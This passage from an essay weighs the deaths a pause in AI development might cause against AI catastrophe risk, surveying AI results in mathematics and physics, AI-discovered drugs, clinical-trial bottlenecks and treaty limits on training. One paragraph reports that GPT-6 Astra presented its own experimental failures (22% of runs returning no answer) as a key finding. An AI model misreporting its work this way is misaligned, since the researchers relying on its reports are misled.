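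Barnett's opponent accepted the framework and agreed that a pause would be wrong if it cut the danger by less than about one percentage point a year and future people counted for nothing. But the opponent expected a considerably larger reduction, and had chosen the 1% figure as an easily defended minimum rather than an estimate. A participant in another debate replied similarly, guessing that a well-timed slowdown of five years or less could halve the risk. Barnett doubted that even a long delay would reduce it by more than a tiny amount, so the two sides could disagree about a pause even if they agreed on the number of deaths.

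Barnett's first opponent, who was in their mid-twenties, thought slowing down was a very good trade for someone unlikely to die soon. Barnett replied that a typical 25-year-old American man has a 4.3% chance of dying before 45, about the same as Barnett's own estimate of the chance that AI will kill him within 20 years. The opponent later used an AI research tool to estimate their own chance of dying over that period at 1.5 to 3%. Chronic illness, where AI medicine would help most clearly, accounted for only 0.5 to 1 percentage point of that. Spread over 20 years, this is at most 0.05 points a year, a fifteenth of the worldwide average death rate. A healthy young person who cared only about their own survival should therefore accept a pause even if it reduced the risk from AI only slightly. Barnett asked whether his opponent had no elderly relatives to care about, which is a fair question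 because a person-affecting view also counts other people's lives.

Other participants doubted that an old person's death should count as much as a young person's, even when both lose the same number of years. One guessed that common-sense morality would justify only about 0.1 points of extra risk to avoid a year's delay, because most people think death is less bad after a long and healthy life. Barnett thought the figure was closer to one point, because societies spend far more on health than on preventing extinction. The other participant replied that, by that standard, people must hardly care about ageing, which gets even less money. Barnett answered that much of ordinary medicine treats the damage of ageing under other names, and that anti-smoking campaigns also slow ageing. The other participant partly agreed.

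Spending is poor evidence here in any case, because people can buy health care for themselves and their parents, but nobody can buy a lower risk of extinction for their own family alone. They would therefore spend less on reducing that risk even if they cared about it just as much. If the true figure is 0.1 points a year, a five-year delay has to cut the risk by only half a point to be worthwhile. If the figure is one point a year, the delay has to cut the risk by five points.

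## Which problems AI has solved so far

The strongest evidence for the capability premise comes from mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the six months to early December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, when no single year had more than four.

A count of solved problems can rise simply because somebody looks for existing solutions. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a list of problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, on which 111 changed from "open" to "solved" during 2024 and the first eight months of 2025. Some of those had solutions years earlier that the list had missed. Ranking problems by mentions helps with this, because a solution is much less likely to be forgotten when many papers discuss the problem.

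The largest single release came from OpenAI on 6 October 2026 and covered 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company's model had tried about 4,000. It fully solved 63% of the 372 and special cases of another 27%. A typical result took about three hours of computing, at a cost the paper puts very roughly at $100 to $1,000. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, single cases that disprove a general claim. The rest mostly needed an argument that covers every case, so the model was doing more than searching for exceptions.

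### Three of the results

The most famous result is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic completed on 20 November with the company's internal Claude models. Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and a formula estimates how many there are below any number x. The formula's error depends on where the zeta function equals zero. Mathematicians already knew that these zeros lie in a vertical strip, and the hypothesis is that they all lie on its centre line.

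In October OpenAI's model had already ruled out zeros in the outer eighth of the strip on each side, which limits the formula's error to roughly x^(7/8). *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) quotes the mathematician Tim Santens, who had thought such a result "complete science fiction". The full hypothesis limits the error to roughly x^(1/2). There are about 280 trillion primes below 10^16. The October result guarantees an error of at most about 100 trillion in that count, and the November result cuts that to about 100 million.

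Another result concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how water and air flow. Mathematicians had long asked whether a smooth flow under these equations must stay smooth or can reach infinite speed in a finite time. In September OpenAI released a proof that it can reach infinite speed. Real water cannot move infinitely fast, so the proof is about the equations and will not help engineers design better pumps.

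In theoretical computer science, Anthropic released a proof of the VP versus VNP conjecture in November. *167 Years, Then a Week* (Herbst, 2026) explains that researchers had treated this problem since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P versus NP, the still-open question of whether every problem whose answer is easy to check is also easy to solve. The conjecture compares two ways of adding up products from a square grid of numbers, where each product takes one number from every row and column. A grid of 20 rows has about 2.4 quintillion such products. The determinant subtracts half of them and adds the rest, and a shortcut computes it with a few thousand multiplications. The permanent adds them all, and the proof shows that no comparable shortcut exists for it as grids grow.

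None of these results directly helps patients. Leech and colleagues rated the practical use of the October zeta result as "none", and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that he knew of no direct practical implications of any result in that release. He also thought that anyone who harped on this misunderstood how mathematics eventually advances science and technology. The results matter to the capability premise mainly as evidence of what AI can work out.

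### Calculations in physics

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI on 50 unpublished physics research problems, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day. One was to work out how fast axions, which are hypothetical particles, turn into light inside a solid. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working alone with web search and the ability to run programs, solved 49 of the problems for under $3 each on average. In several cases the testers first marked it wrong, then discovered that the human expert had made the mistake. Without web search it still solved 46, apparently because it had memorised much of the literature.

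Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems, in which a researcher extends an earlier result with known techniques. They reported no notable breakthrough by autonomous AI in theoretical physics. In their experience, agents asked to propose new problems focused on details that people find uninteresting, and agents that got stuck were bad at switching to an easier question that was still worth answering.

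*PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes problems that require working out what follows when a theory's assumptions change. Without outside help, the best of five models solved 74% of these and the worst solved 19%. The tests used different problems, so the scores are not directly comparable, but the models still made conceptual errors when they had tools.

### Answers that a computer can check

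Programs such as Lean can check a mathematical proof without any information about the world, because they accept it only if every step follows from earlier ones. OpenAI's model used this approach to prove that Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. The written proof was 1,147 pages long. Linford (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that the physicists OpenAI appointed affirmed the Lean version while the written one was still unreleased.

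Other problems have answers that a short program can test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes a collection of these, all unsolved when the research group chose them. One is to find a grid of 668 rows and columns, filled with +1s and −1s, in which any two rows match in exactly half their places. A computer can check a proposed grid in a moment by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows, but there are 2^446,224 possible grids, far too many to try one by one.

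Quick checks let a user discard failed attempts. They also help with training, because a developer can reward each success without waiting for a person to judge it.

A proposed treatment for Alzheimer's disease has no such check. Even if the reasoning behind it is correct, the treatment might fail because of some fact about neurons that nobody has measured. Researchers have to test it in cells, animals and eventually people, and wait for the results.

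### Proteins and cells

Predicting the shape of a protein falls between these extremes. A protein is a folded chain of small molecules, and its shape largely determines what it does. Measuring one shape in a laboratory could take months or years. AlphaFold, a narrow AI from Google DeepMind, learned to predict a protein's shape from its chain. In a 2020 competition, the organisers compared its predictions with newly measured shapes they had kept secret, and many of the predictions were about as accurate as the measurements. DeepMind later published predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

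A predicted protein shape has to be checked against experimental measurements, because no proof can establish that it is right. AlphaFold worked because biologists had spent half a century putting measured shapes into a public archive, which held about 170,000 by 2020. Developers could check a prediction against the archive immediately instead of waiting for a new experiment. Even a perfect prediction doesn't show whether blocking the protein would help a patient.

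Designing a new protein depends more on laboratory work. According to Linford's *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab* (2026), OpenAI reported that 35 of 322 lab-made proteins designed with GPT-6.2 attached to their intended targets. That is impressive for a general-purpose model, and many drugs begin to work by attaching to a target. But laboratory tests were needed to identify the 35, and a protein that attaches to its target is still far from being a medicine.

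Modeling a whole cell is a harder version of the same problem. A useful model would predict how a cell responds to a drug or a mutation. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, so a laboratory could switch off about 200 million pairs of genes in each of hundreds of cell types, even before it varied the dose or timing of a drug. Developers wouldn't need to measure every combination, just as AlphaFold didn't need every protein, but nobody knows how many they would need for a model to predict the rest.

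For now, much of AI's help to biologists is with tasks such as reviewing literature, writing and coding. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that biologists acknowledge using language models for such tasks almost as much as they acknowledge using specialised tools like AlphaFold.

### The timetable so far

Diamandis and Wissner-Gross predicted that AI would solve mathematics, code and physics in 2026 and 2027, when The Innermost Loop predicts these fields will become "formal verification utilities". With a year to go, that looks like a good forecast for mathematics, although a model that makes progress on one in eleven hard problems falls short of their standard for a solved field, which they compare to tap water. Code suits AI for similar reasons. Bogaart and colleagues describe a freely available model that built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox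 browser for about $1,000 each, and a test can show whether such an attack works. In physics the forecast holds for calculations, but a claim about dark matter would still need evidence from a detector.

This success is weak evidence that the next phase, which includes biology and runs to 2031, will succeed. Someone who thought AI would solve only quickly checkable problems could have predicted the same results in 2026. The two views lead to different predictions in biology, where the timetable depends on a "Virtual Cell" that researchers have not yet built.

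### How much of the ability carries over to biology

Some of AI's success in mathematics should carry over to biology. The mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his own favourite tricks, replacing a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Biology also has an enormous literature, and a system that knew all of it could spot when a method from one specialty fits a problem in another.

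How much AI would speed up research depends on how long the experiments take. Suppose a ten-month project consists of four months of reading, planning and analysis and six month-long rounds of laboratory work. AI that did all the reading, planning and analysis instantly would cut the project to six months, making it about 1.7 times as fast. To reach the tenfold gain that Amodei predicts, the AI would also have to reduce the laboratory work from six rounds to one.

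So the tenfold gain requires good first guesses about living things. AI's results in mathematics are little evidence that it can make them, because a wrong guess there costs so little. OpenAI's model produced nothing worth publishing on about nine problems in ten, and if failures cost as much as successes, each wasted a few hundred dollars of computing. About nine in ten of the proteins also failed, but a laboratory had to make and test every one. Laboratories can test many proteins at once, so that failure rate may be tolerable. It would be much less tolerable in a study that had to wait for mice to grow old.

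### Where models fall short in open-ended research

Researchers also have to choose a question and notice when a result is wrong. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

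*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an error in an earlier round of the tests. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but let them write too little text to finish their work, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then reported those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Lean, which checks mathematical proofs automatically, would reject a proof with a comparable flaw, but in biology a contaminated sample can look like a discovery until another laboratory fails to reproduce the result.

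AI faces other obstacles besides slow experiments. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to invent a training technique as good as one in a human-written paper they had never seen. The models could run their own experiments, with thousands of dollars' worth of processor time. Their best efforts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement. This shortfall seems to come from the quality of the ideas, since there were no cells to grow and success was easy to measure.

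### The limits that fell

Optimists can reply that people have announced limits like these before, and AI kept passing them. A few years ago critics mocked language models for failing to multiply reliably. By mid-2025 the best systems had matched gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and about 16 months later AI solved the Riemann hypothesis. An early version of Astra also solved ten open problems for about $2,000 of computing. In a post on that result, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi recalls that people used to gloat about how bad these models were at mathematics. The finished model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath's research-level questions, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement.

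Even Epoch AI's results partly support the optimistic view. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from their tests because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. That model averaged 65% on their grading scheme in October, and its successor, Fable 5.2, averaged 82% in November. It would be rash to assume that AI models will still have poor judgement about research questions in 2031.

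The reply is less convincing against the need for experiments. Developers fixed bad multiplication by building better models, but a better model cannot make a mouse age faster. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, but its definition covers only intellectual tasks done with a computer and explicitly excludes dealing with the physical world.

AlphaFold is a better precedent for the optimist than any theorem, because it let researchers use a computer to solve a problem that had required laboratory work. This was possible because the measurements it learned from already existed. Amodei's schedule is therefore most believable for diseases where researchers have such data or robots could collect it within a few years, and least believable for ageing, where researchers still lack a quick and reliable measure of success.

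## From a scientific discovery to a saved life

If an AI worked out the cause of Alzheimer's disease tomorrow, people would go on dying of it for years. Someone would still have to turn the finding into a drug, test it on patients, manufacture it and get it to the people who need it. The conversion premise is that all this will happen quickly and for most people.

### The steps from target to patient

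Researchers usually begin with a target, such as a protein that helps cause a disease. They look for a molecule that changes what the target does, then test it on cells and animals. In Phase 1 trials, they give the drug to 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, to find a safe dose. In Phase 2, they give it to up to several hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. In Phase 3, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in 300 to 3,000 patients. A regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then reviews the results.

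The trial figures below come from the FDA, as reproduced in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The usual time to find a molecule comes from *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*, a review of AI in drug discovery.

| Step | Usual time | Share that moves on | What AI has changed so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target and molecule | 3 to 5 years | No comparable figure | Much faster, about 18 months in one well-documented case |
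| Animal and safety tests | A year or more | No comparable figure | Little |
| Phase 1 | Several months | About 70% | Perhaps more drugs pass |
| Phase 2 | Several months to 2 years | About 33% | No clear gain |
| Phase 3 | 1 to 4 years | 25 to 30% | Too few results to tell |
| Regulator's review | 6 to 10 months | Most | Little |
| Manufacture and delivery | Months to decades | Varies by country | Little |

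On these figures, only about 6% of the drugs that enter phase 1 get through phase 3 (0.70 × 0.33 × 0.275). IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026) puts the success rate nearer 10% and the length of the whole process at 10 to 15 years. That is longer than the phases combined because companies also spend time planning trials, raising money and recruiting patients.

A widely quoted estimate from Tufts University puts the cost of drug development at $2.6 billion per approved drug. The charity Médecins Sans Frontières thinks this is absurdly high, and points to non-profit developers that it says have produced drugs for at most $186 million each, including the cost of failures. By either estimate, much of the money is spent on drugs that never reach patients.

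AI has mainly shortened the search for a molecule. If a drug takes twelve years to develop and the search takes four of them, an AI that finished the search in a day would still leave eight years of work. Choosing better candidates would help more than finding them faster. If AI doubled the share of drugs that pass phase 2, the same number of candidates would yield twice as many medicines, although companies would have to run twice as many phase 3 trials.

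### Rentosertib

As of October 2026 the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. The best-documented candidate is rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that typically kills patients two to four years after diagnosis, according to the trade publication PharmaVoice.

Insilico's software picked out a protein called TNIK, which researchers had studied in cancer but had not tried to block in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. Another of its programs generated molecules to block it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren and colleagues, 2024) reports that getting from the target to a drug candidate took about 18 months. A phase 1 trial in 78 healthy people then found the drug tolerable.

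The next trial was a phase 2a, a small, early phase 2 trial. *AI Meets IPF*, an account by Insilico's own researchers on Springer Nature Communities, describes how they randomly assigned 71 patients at 22 sites in China to four groups. Three groups of 18 took the drug, at 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day, or 60 mg once a day, and the other 17 patients took a placebo. Neither patients nor doctors knew who was getting which treatment. About half the patients were also taking one of the two standard drugs for the disease.

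After 12 weeks the researchers measured how much air each patient could force out after a deep breath. In the 60 mg group, that volume had risen by an average of 98.4 millilitres (mL) (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9). In the placebo group, it had fallen by 20.3 mL (interval −116.1 to 75.6). *TechBio 3.0* gives about 80 mL as the smallest change that matters to a patient.

The gap between the groups was therefore about 119 mL, which would be a real benefit in a disease where existing drugs only slow the decline. But the groups were tiny, and a rough calculation from the two intervals puts the true gap anywhere between about −10 and +250 mL, so chance could still explain it. The 60 mg group also had the best result of the three doses, and picking the best of three results tends to overstate a drug's effect. Buntz (2025) reported in *Insilico's AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in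 first phase 2a trial results* that most patients who stopped treatment did so because of liver problems or diarrhoea.

Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first patient in the phase 3 trial had received rentosertib. The trial will follow about 320 patients for a year at 47 Chinese centres, with the main results expected in October 2029, according to the trial registry. The same month, TechSpot's *An AI-developed drug appeared to make patients biologically younger* (2026) covered a further finding, based on chemical markers of ageing. Such markers would be valuable if they predicted how long people live, but nobody has yet shown that patients on rentosertib live longer.

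### The rest of the record

Zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, is closer to approval. In two phase 3 trials, about 70% of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13% on placebo. It also outperformed an approved drug for the condition in a direct comparison. The FDA should decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

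Whether AI deserves the credit is disputed. Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered the drug, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations and targeted a protein that other companies were already pursuing. Its research president told PharmaVoice that "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use". Nimbus identified the compound in 2020, so even this highly effective drug will have taken about seven years to get from molecule to regulatory decision. Approval would be a success for AI medicine, but it would save few lives because psoriasis kills few people.

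Other results are mixed:

- Generate Biomedicines used AI to improve an antibody for severe asthma, now in two phase 3 trials of 786 people each. Recruitment began in January 2026 and should finish in the first half of 2028.
- Recursion used AI to find a new use for an existing drug, against a condition in which patients grow hundreds of precancerous polyps in the bowel. In an early trial, the typical patient's polyp burden fell by 43% in three months.
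- Recursion dropped its lead AI-discovered programme in 2025 after the early signs of benefit failed to hold up, according to ProMarket.
- Verge Genomics' treatment for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, failed to get past an early trial.
- Isomorphic Labs, which builds on AlphaFold, put off its first human trials to the end of 2026, MedCity News reports.

Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) pooled results of this kind in an analysis that IntuitionLabs summarises. Between 80 and 90% of AI-discovered molecules passed phase 1, compared with a historical average of 40 to 65%, though the gain looks smaller against the FDA's figure of 70%. About 40% passed phase 2, which is typical. The phase 2 result matters more because phase 1 mostly tests safety, so a safe drug can pass it without working.

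This record can't establish how good AI is at designing drugs today, because the drugs now in late trials came from the software of several years ago, and general-purpose models have improved enormously since. But the years of testing that make the evidence out of date also delay new drugs. If a model found an excellent molecule this month and it moved at zasocitinib's pace, the regulator would decide whether to approve it around the end of 2033.

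### Amodei's case for a compressed century

Amodei does not think intelligence can do everything at once, and calls it no "magic fairy dust". He lists five things that can hold up even a very intelligent system:

- The outside world runs at its own speed, so cells take days to grow and animal studies take months.
- Data may be missing, in which case a better theorist still cannot choose between theories.
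- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict.
- Laws, habits and ethical limits restrict what researchers may do to people.
- Physical laws rule some things out altogether.

Economists ask how much more a farm would produce with one more worker when it is already short of land. Amodei wants people to ask, likewise, how much more a field would achieve with smarter researchers and everything else unchanged. He thinks the answer in biology is a lot, partly because researchers took a long time to see what they could do with CRISPR.

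He argues that 50 to 100 years of progress could fit into 5 to 10 because much of the research can be done in parallel. Some discoveries depend on earlier ones, but he thinks most do not, so millions of AI researchers could pursue hundreds of them at once. Experiments that must follow one another still set a minimum time, but he is open to the idea that even a thousand years of progress could happen within ten years. He also expects the limits to loosen. AI might develop laboratory tissues that replace some animal studies, or help redesign the trial system.

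Amodei blames much of the slowness of clinical trials on weak drugs. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so only a huge trial can show whether it is worth taking. Weaker drugs do need larger trials. By a common rule of thumb, each group in a trial needs about 16/d² patients, where d is the drug's effect divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients vary. If the effect is as large as the standard deviation, 16 patients per group are enough. If it is a tenth as large, the trial needs 1,600 per group. Rentosertib's apparent effect was about two thirds of the standard deviation, so a trial would need nearly 40 patients per group, about twice as many as the phase 2a trial had.

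His example of what is possible is the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, which regulators cleared in nine months and, he thinks, should have cleared in about two. He expects a really effective drug to need about a year from start to finish. At that speed a team could make seven attempts in seven years, applying what it learned from each to the next, whereas at zasocitinib's speed it would complete only one. Much of the disagreement about the compressed century is about how long one attempt takes.

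Rentosertib's timetable partly supports Amodei. Phase 2a began in June 2023, and phase 3 results are expected six years and four months later. Patients take the drug for 12 weeks in the first trial and 52 weeks in the second, so treatment, the part set by the disease's slow biology, takes up only about 15 of those 76 months. Just over two years passed between the last patient finishing phase 2a and the first patient starting phase 3. Better organisation could shorten much of the time not spent on treatment.

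### What may stay slow

COVID-19 was an unusually easy disease to run a trial on. It was spreading so fast that unvaccinated volunteers soon caught it, and infections showed up within days. To test a drug that prevents Alzheimer's, researchers would have to give it to people who are still well, then wait years for some of them to fall ill. Unless the drug itself takes years to work, enrolling more volunteers can shorten the trial, since 10,000 people followed for one year produce about as many cases as 2,000 followed for five.

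A powerful drug still needs large safety trials. However well it works, a trial needs about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000. Regulators might reasonably accept uncertainty about rare side effects in a drug for dying patients, but they would be less willing to accept it in an anti-ageing pill that billions of healthy people would take.

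Sceptics also object that disease is still poorly understood. ProMarket argues that a drug can fail because the molecule is wrong or because the biological hypothesis behind it is wrong, and that AI has largely solved the first problem but made little progress on the second. The chemist Derek Lowe, whom IntuitionLabs cites, similarly thinks AI is still poor at choosing targets and predicting what will be toxic to people. In lung fibrosis, for example, Ren and colleagues note that earlier targets looked plausible and then failed in patients. A mouse with artificially scarred lungs is only a rough model of a 70-year-old whose lungs have been scarring for years.

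"Barely touched" may be too strong, because Insilico's software chose rentosertib's target as well as its molecule. A good phase 3 result would show that AI can sometimes choose the right target. But of the 6,147 drugs in development that Jayatunga and colleagues counted, only 24 had a target that AI had discovered.

AI might build better disease models, as Amodei hopes. Doctors would have good reason to trust a simulated patient only after its predictions had matched what happened to real patients. Researchers could run a quick first test against old trials, because they already know how thousands of drugs turned out. A kind of treatment that nobody has tried, such as one that slows ageing, has no old results to test against, so the first check would take as long as an ordinary trial.

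### Ways to run trials faster

More money could shorten some delays. A company could plan phase 3 and sign up hospitals while phase 2 is still running, which might have eliminated most of rentosertib's two-year gap. About two in three drugs fail phase 2, so most of this preparation would be wasted. A company watching its costs won't pay for that, but a government might if it valued the years lost to delay.

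Researchers can also test several treatments at once in a single trial, as Britain's RECOVERY trial did for COVID-19 in 2020. It ran in ordinary hospitals and compared each treatment with the same group of patients receiving the usual care. Within about 100 days it showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths.

A more controversial proposal is to approve drugs on early evidence and check later whether they help people live longer. A regulator that accepted the 12-week breathing results could have approved rentosertib in 2025. One of the lead investigators expects approval three to four years after the start of phase 3, or around 2030. Most people diagnosed in 2025 will have died by then. If the drug works, they will have lost years of life to the delay. If the result was a fluke, early approval would have given them liver problems without helping them, and made it harder to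 recruit patients for the trial that would have revealed the mistake.

Amodei also suggests new jurisdictions where clinical trials involve less bureaucracy. That would help where paperwork is the obstacle, but trials there would still need enough patients with the disease and enough staff to monitor them.

### A fixed lag and a queue

Both sides cite slow clinical trials and often draw the wrong conclusion. Whether slow trials make delaying AI less harmful depends on why they are slow.

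Suppose every treatment takes eight years to get from discovery to patients, and any number of treatments can go through at once. If AI finds a cure in 2030, patients get it in 2038. If AI arrives a year later, they get it in 2039. A cure that saves a million people a year would then save a million fewer, just as it would if trials were instant. With the eight-year lag, though, those million are the people who would have needed the cure in 2038. About 700 million people will die before then either way, so faster AI would not save most of the terminally ill patients whom advocates cite today.

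Suppose instead that trial centres can test only 50 drugs a year and that 500 are already waiting. AI arrives in 2030 and adds 200 more candidates a year, but the centres still test only 50. If AI arrived a year later, they would test just as many, because they would work through the old queue in the meantime. Without new candidates the queue would last ten years, so a delay shorter than that would not reduce the number of trials. If ordinary research adds r candidates a year, the queue lasts 500 / (50 − r) years, or 25 years when r is 30. If r is 50 or more, the queue never empties.

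That result assumes AI's candidates are no better than the ones already waiting. Suppose 6% of tested drugs succeed, so 50 tests a year yield three approvals. The table gives the effect of AI in four cases, assuming the centres always test the best candidates first.

| What AI provides | Approvals a year without AI | Approvals a year with AI | Cost of a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| More candidates of the same quality | 3 | 3 | None |
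| Candidates twice as likely to succeed | 3 | 6 | 3 drugs |
| Trials that use half as much capacity | 3 | 6 | 3 drugs |
| Better candidates and leaner trials | 3 | 12 | 9 drugs |

So a queue keeps the harm from delay small only if AI merely produces more ideas. Amodei forecasts something much closer to the last row, while the sceptics who say AI has improved the molecules but not the biological hypotheses behind them describe something closer to the first.

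AI could create a similar queue across science. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, calls validation a new bottleneck. It says the biggest question for policymakers and science funders is how to check the coming wave of AI-generated ideas.

Some of those ideas will come from tools that generate hypotheses. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* describes two, Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin, which did in hours what would take a research team weeks or months. Robin proposed a treatment for a common cause of blindness, but somebody still has to find out whether it works.

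This is only indirect evidence about medicines, because a hypothesis is a long way from a drug that is ready for patients, and many of the untested ideas may not be worth testing. Funding problems are a more direct sign that drug development is short of capacity rather than intelligence. Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025) reports that Recursion shelved three prospective drugs to cut costs, at a time when investment in AI drug companies was falling.

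Medicine probably lacks both trial capacity and good candidate treatments, in proportions that differ by disease. Where treatments are waiting to be tested, governments can save lives by paying for more trials, with or without better AI. Doing so would also make delaying AI more harmful later, because larger trial capacity would clear the queue sooner and leave trial centres short of good candidates.

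### Cures that do not reach people

A treatment can pass every trial and still not reach most of the patients it could save. Tuberculosis and measles together still kill more than a million people a year, although antibiotics cure most cases of tuberculosis and a cheap vaccine prevents measles. *Mortality due to low-quality health systems in the universal health coverage era* (Kruk et al., 2018) estimates that 8.6 million people in 137 low- and middle-income countries died in 2016 of conditions that good health care could have treated, or roughly one in seven deaths worldwide.

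Only 3.6 million of these people had gone without care, while the other 5 million had received poor care. Shipping more medicine would therefore not have saved most of them. They needed a correct diagnosis, a nurse who noticed they were getting worse, or a hospital with working equipment.

Amodei is more hopeful. He thinks medical inventions, unlike nuclear power or supersonic flight, have an unusually good record of being used, and that patients generally get the drugs that companies develop. That is a fair description of rich countries. He grants that wiping out infectious disease everywhere depends on poverty and inequality.

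CRISPR, his own favourite example, illustrates the difficulty. Scientists showed in 2012 that they could use it to edit genes, and in 2023 regulators approved Casgevy, a CRISPR treatment for sickle-cell disease. The treatment has an American list price of $2.2 million and requires chemotherapy in a specialist hospital. Most people with the disease live in sub-Saharan Africa, where few hospitals could provide it even if it were free.

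Pills spread more easily, but not immediately. From 1996, drug combinations made HIV a manageable disease in rich countries, at a cost of more than $10,000 a year per patient. In 2001 an Indian manufacturer offered them for about $350 a year, but most African patients still waited years longer. AI might shorten such waits by finding cheaper ways to make drugs or by guiding health workers with little training, though whether it does will depend partly on who pays.

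The number of lives saved by an AI-discovered cure therefore depends on both how well it works and how many patients receive it. If a disease kills a million people a year and the cure works in 90% of patients but reaches only 40% of them, it saves 360,000 a year. People who would never receive the cure lose nothing if AI is delayed, so estimates of deaths from delay should exclude them. A cure for all heart disease and cancer would avert about half of the world's deaths if everyone received it, but only 30% if it reached 60% of patients. The break-even risk for a one-year delay would then fall from 0.38 percentage points to about 0.23.

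## Whether the cures need superintelligence

A cure saves the same number of lives whichever tool finds it. The solve-everything argument therefore holds only if nothing safer than superintelligence, or than the race to build it, would find the cures about as quickly.

### The reply that "now or never" is a false choice

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that superintelligence could cure cancer, heart disease and ageing far sooner than people could. They argue that if a superintelligence built in a hurry did what its makers hoped, more people would die because of a delay. But they expect it to kill everyone, including the patients, so patients would lose nothing from a delay and would gain time for researchers to pursue gene therapies and cancer vaccines with help from narrow AI. Patients who would die too soon could choose brain preservation. Any AI able to offer immortality could almost surely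 revive a well-preserved person, so a later and safer superintelligence might still save them.

The argument depends heavily on how likely catastrophe is. Suppose a superintelligence would certainly cure a particular dying patient if it didn't cause a catastrophe. If the probability of catastrophe is 95%, launching now gives the patient a 5% chance of a cure, so brain preservation is better even if it works only one time in ten. If the probability is 10%, preservation would have to work more than nine times in ten to be better. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book calls its central thesis unproven, partly because the book does not settle how hard alignment is or whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

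Brain preservation also helps only the people who use it. Bostrom thinks there is a decent chance that existing methods work, but notes that hardly anyone has signed up and that the social obstacles are formidable. Nearly all of the 62 million people who die each year would go without it.

The larger weakness is how long the alternative might take. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), from the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, drafted a treaty for a halt that could last decades. They think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. A cure that arrives in thirty years would be too late for most people who are 70 now.

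Ordinary medical progress can be very slow. In *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer*, the physician Emilia Javorsky (2026) recalls looking up five-year survival for oesophageal cancer after her father's diagnosis and finding that it was 20%. Fourteen years later it was 21.9%. Medicine as a whole has done better, but if the world's age-adjusted death rate keeps falling at the pace of 2000 to 2023, it will take about 45 years to halve.

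If a superintelligence averted 30 million deaths a year and ordinary medicine, improving steadily, took those 45 years to catch up, never launching the superintelligence would result in about 675 million extra deaths (30 million × 45 ÷ 2), equal to 8% of humanity. Counting deaths alone, launching today would be better than never launching if the probability of catastrophe were below about 7.5%. If narrow AI doubled the pace of ordinary medicine, the extra deaths would fall to about 340 million and the break-even probability to about 4%. Both figures would be much higher if superintelligence ended ageing and ordinary medicine did not.

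### Four things people call "slowing AI"

How much medicine would lose also depends on what exactly slows down.

| What slows | What medicine keeps | What medicine loses |
|---|---|---|
| Larger training runs | Existing general models and most narrow tools | Advances that need a more capable general model |
| Public release | Use by the developer and its chosen partners | Some months of use by everyone else |
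| Dangerous uses | Most medical research | Some work on vaccines and infections |
| All AI research | Existing tools and ordinary research | New narrow tools as well as new general models |

Scher and colleagues' treaty is mainly of the first kind. It would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, slightly fewer than some leading models of 2025 needed, and require approval for runs above 10^22. It would also restrict research into better general methods, but people could keep using existing models.

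AlphaFold's training was small enough to need no approval, but by the usual estimate, training Evo 2, a model that reads and writes DNA, took about twice the limit. Evo 2 has 40 billion adjustable numbers and learned from about nine trillion letters of DNA, which works out to about 2 × 10^24 operations (6 × 40 billion × 9 trillion). The draft lets officials exempt medical technology, so how much medicine lost would depend on how readily they granted exemptions.

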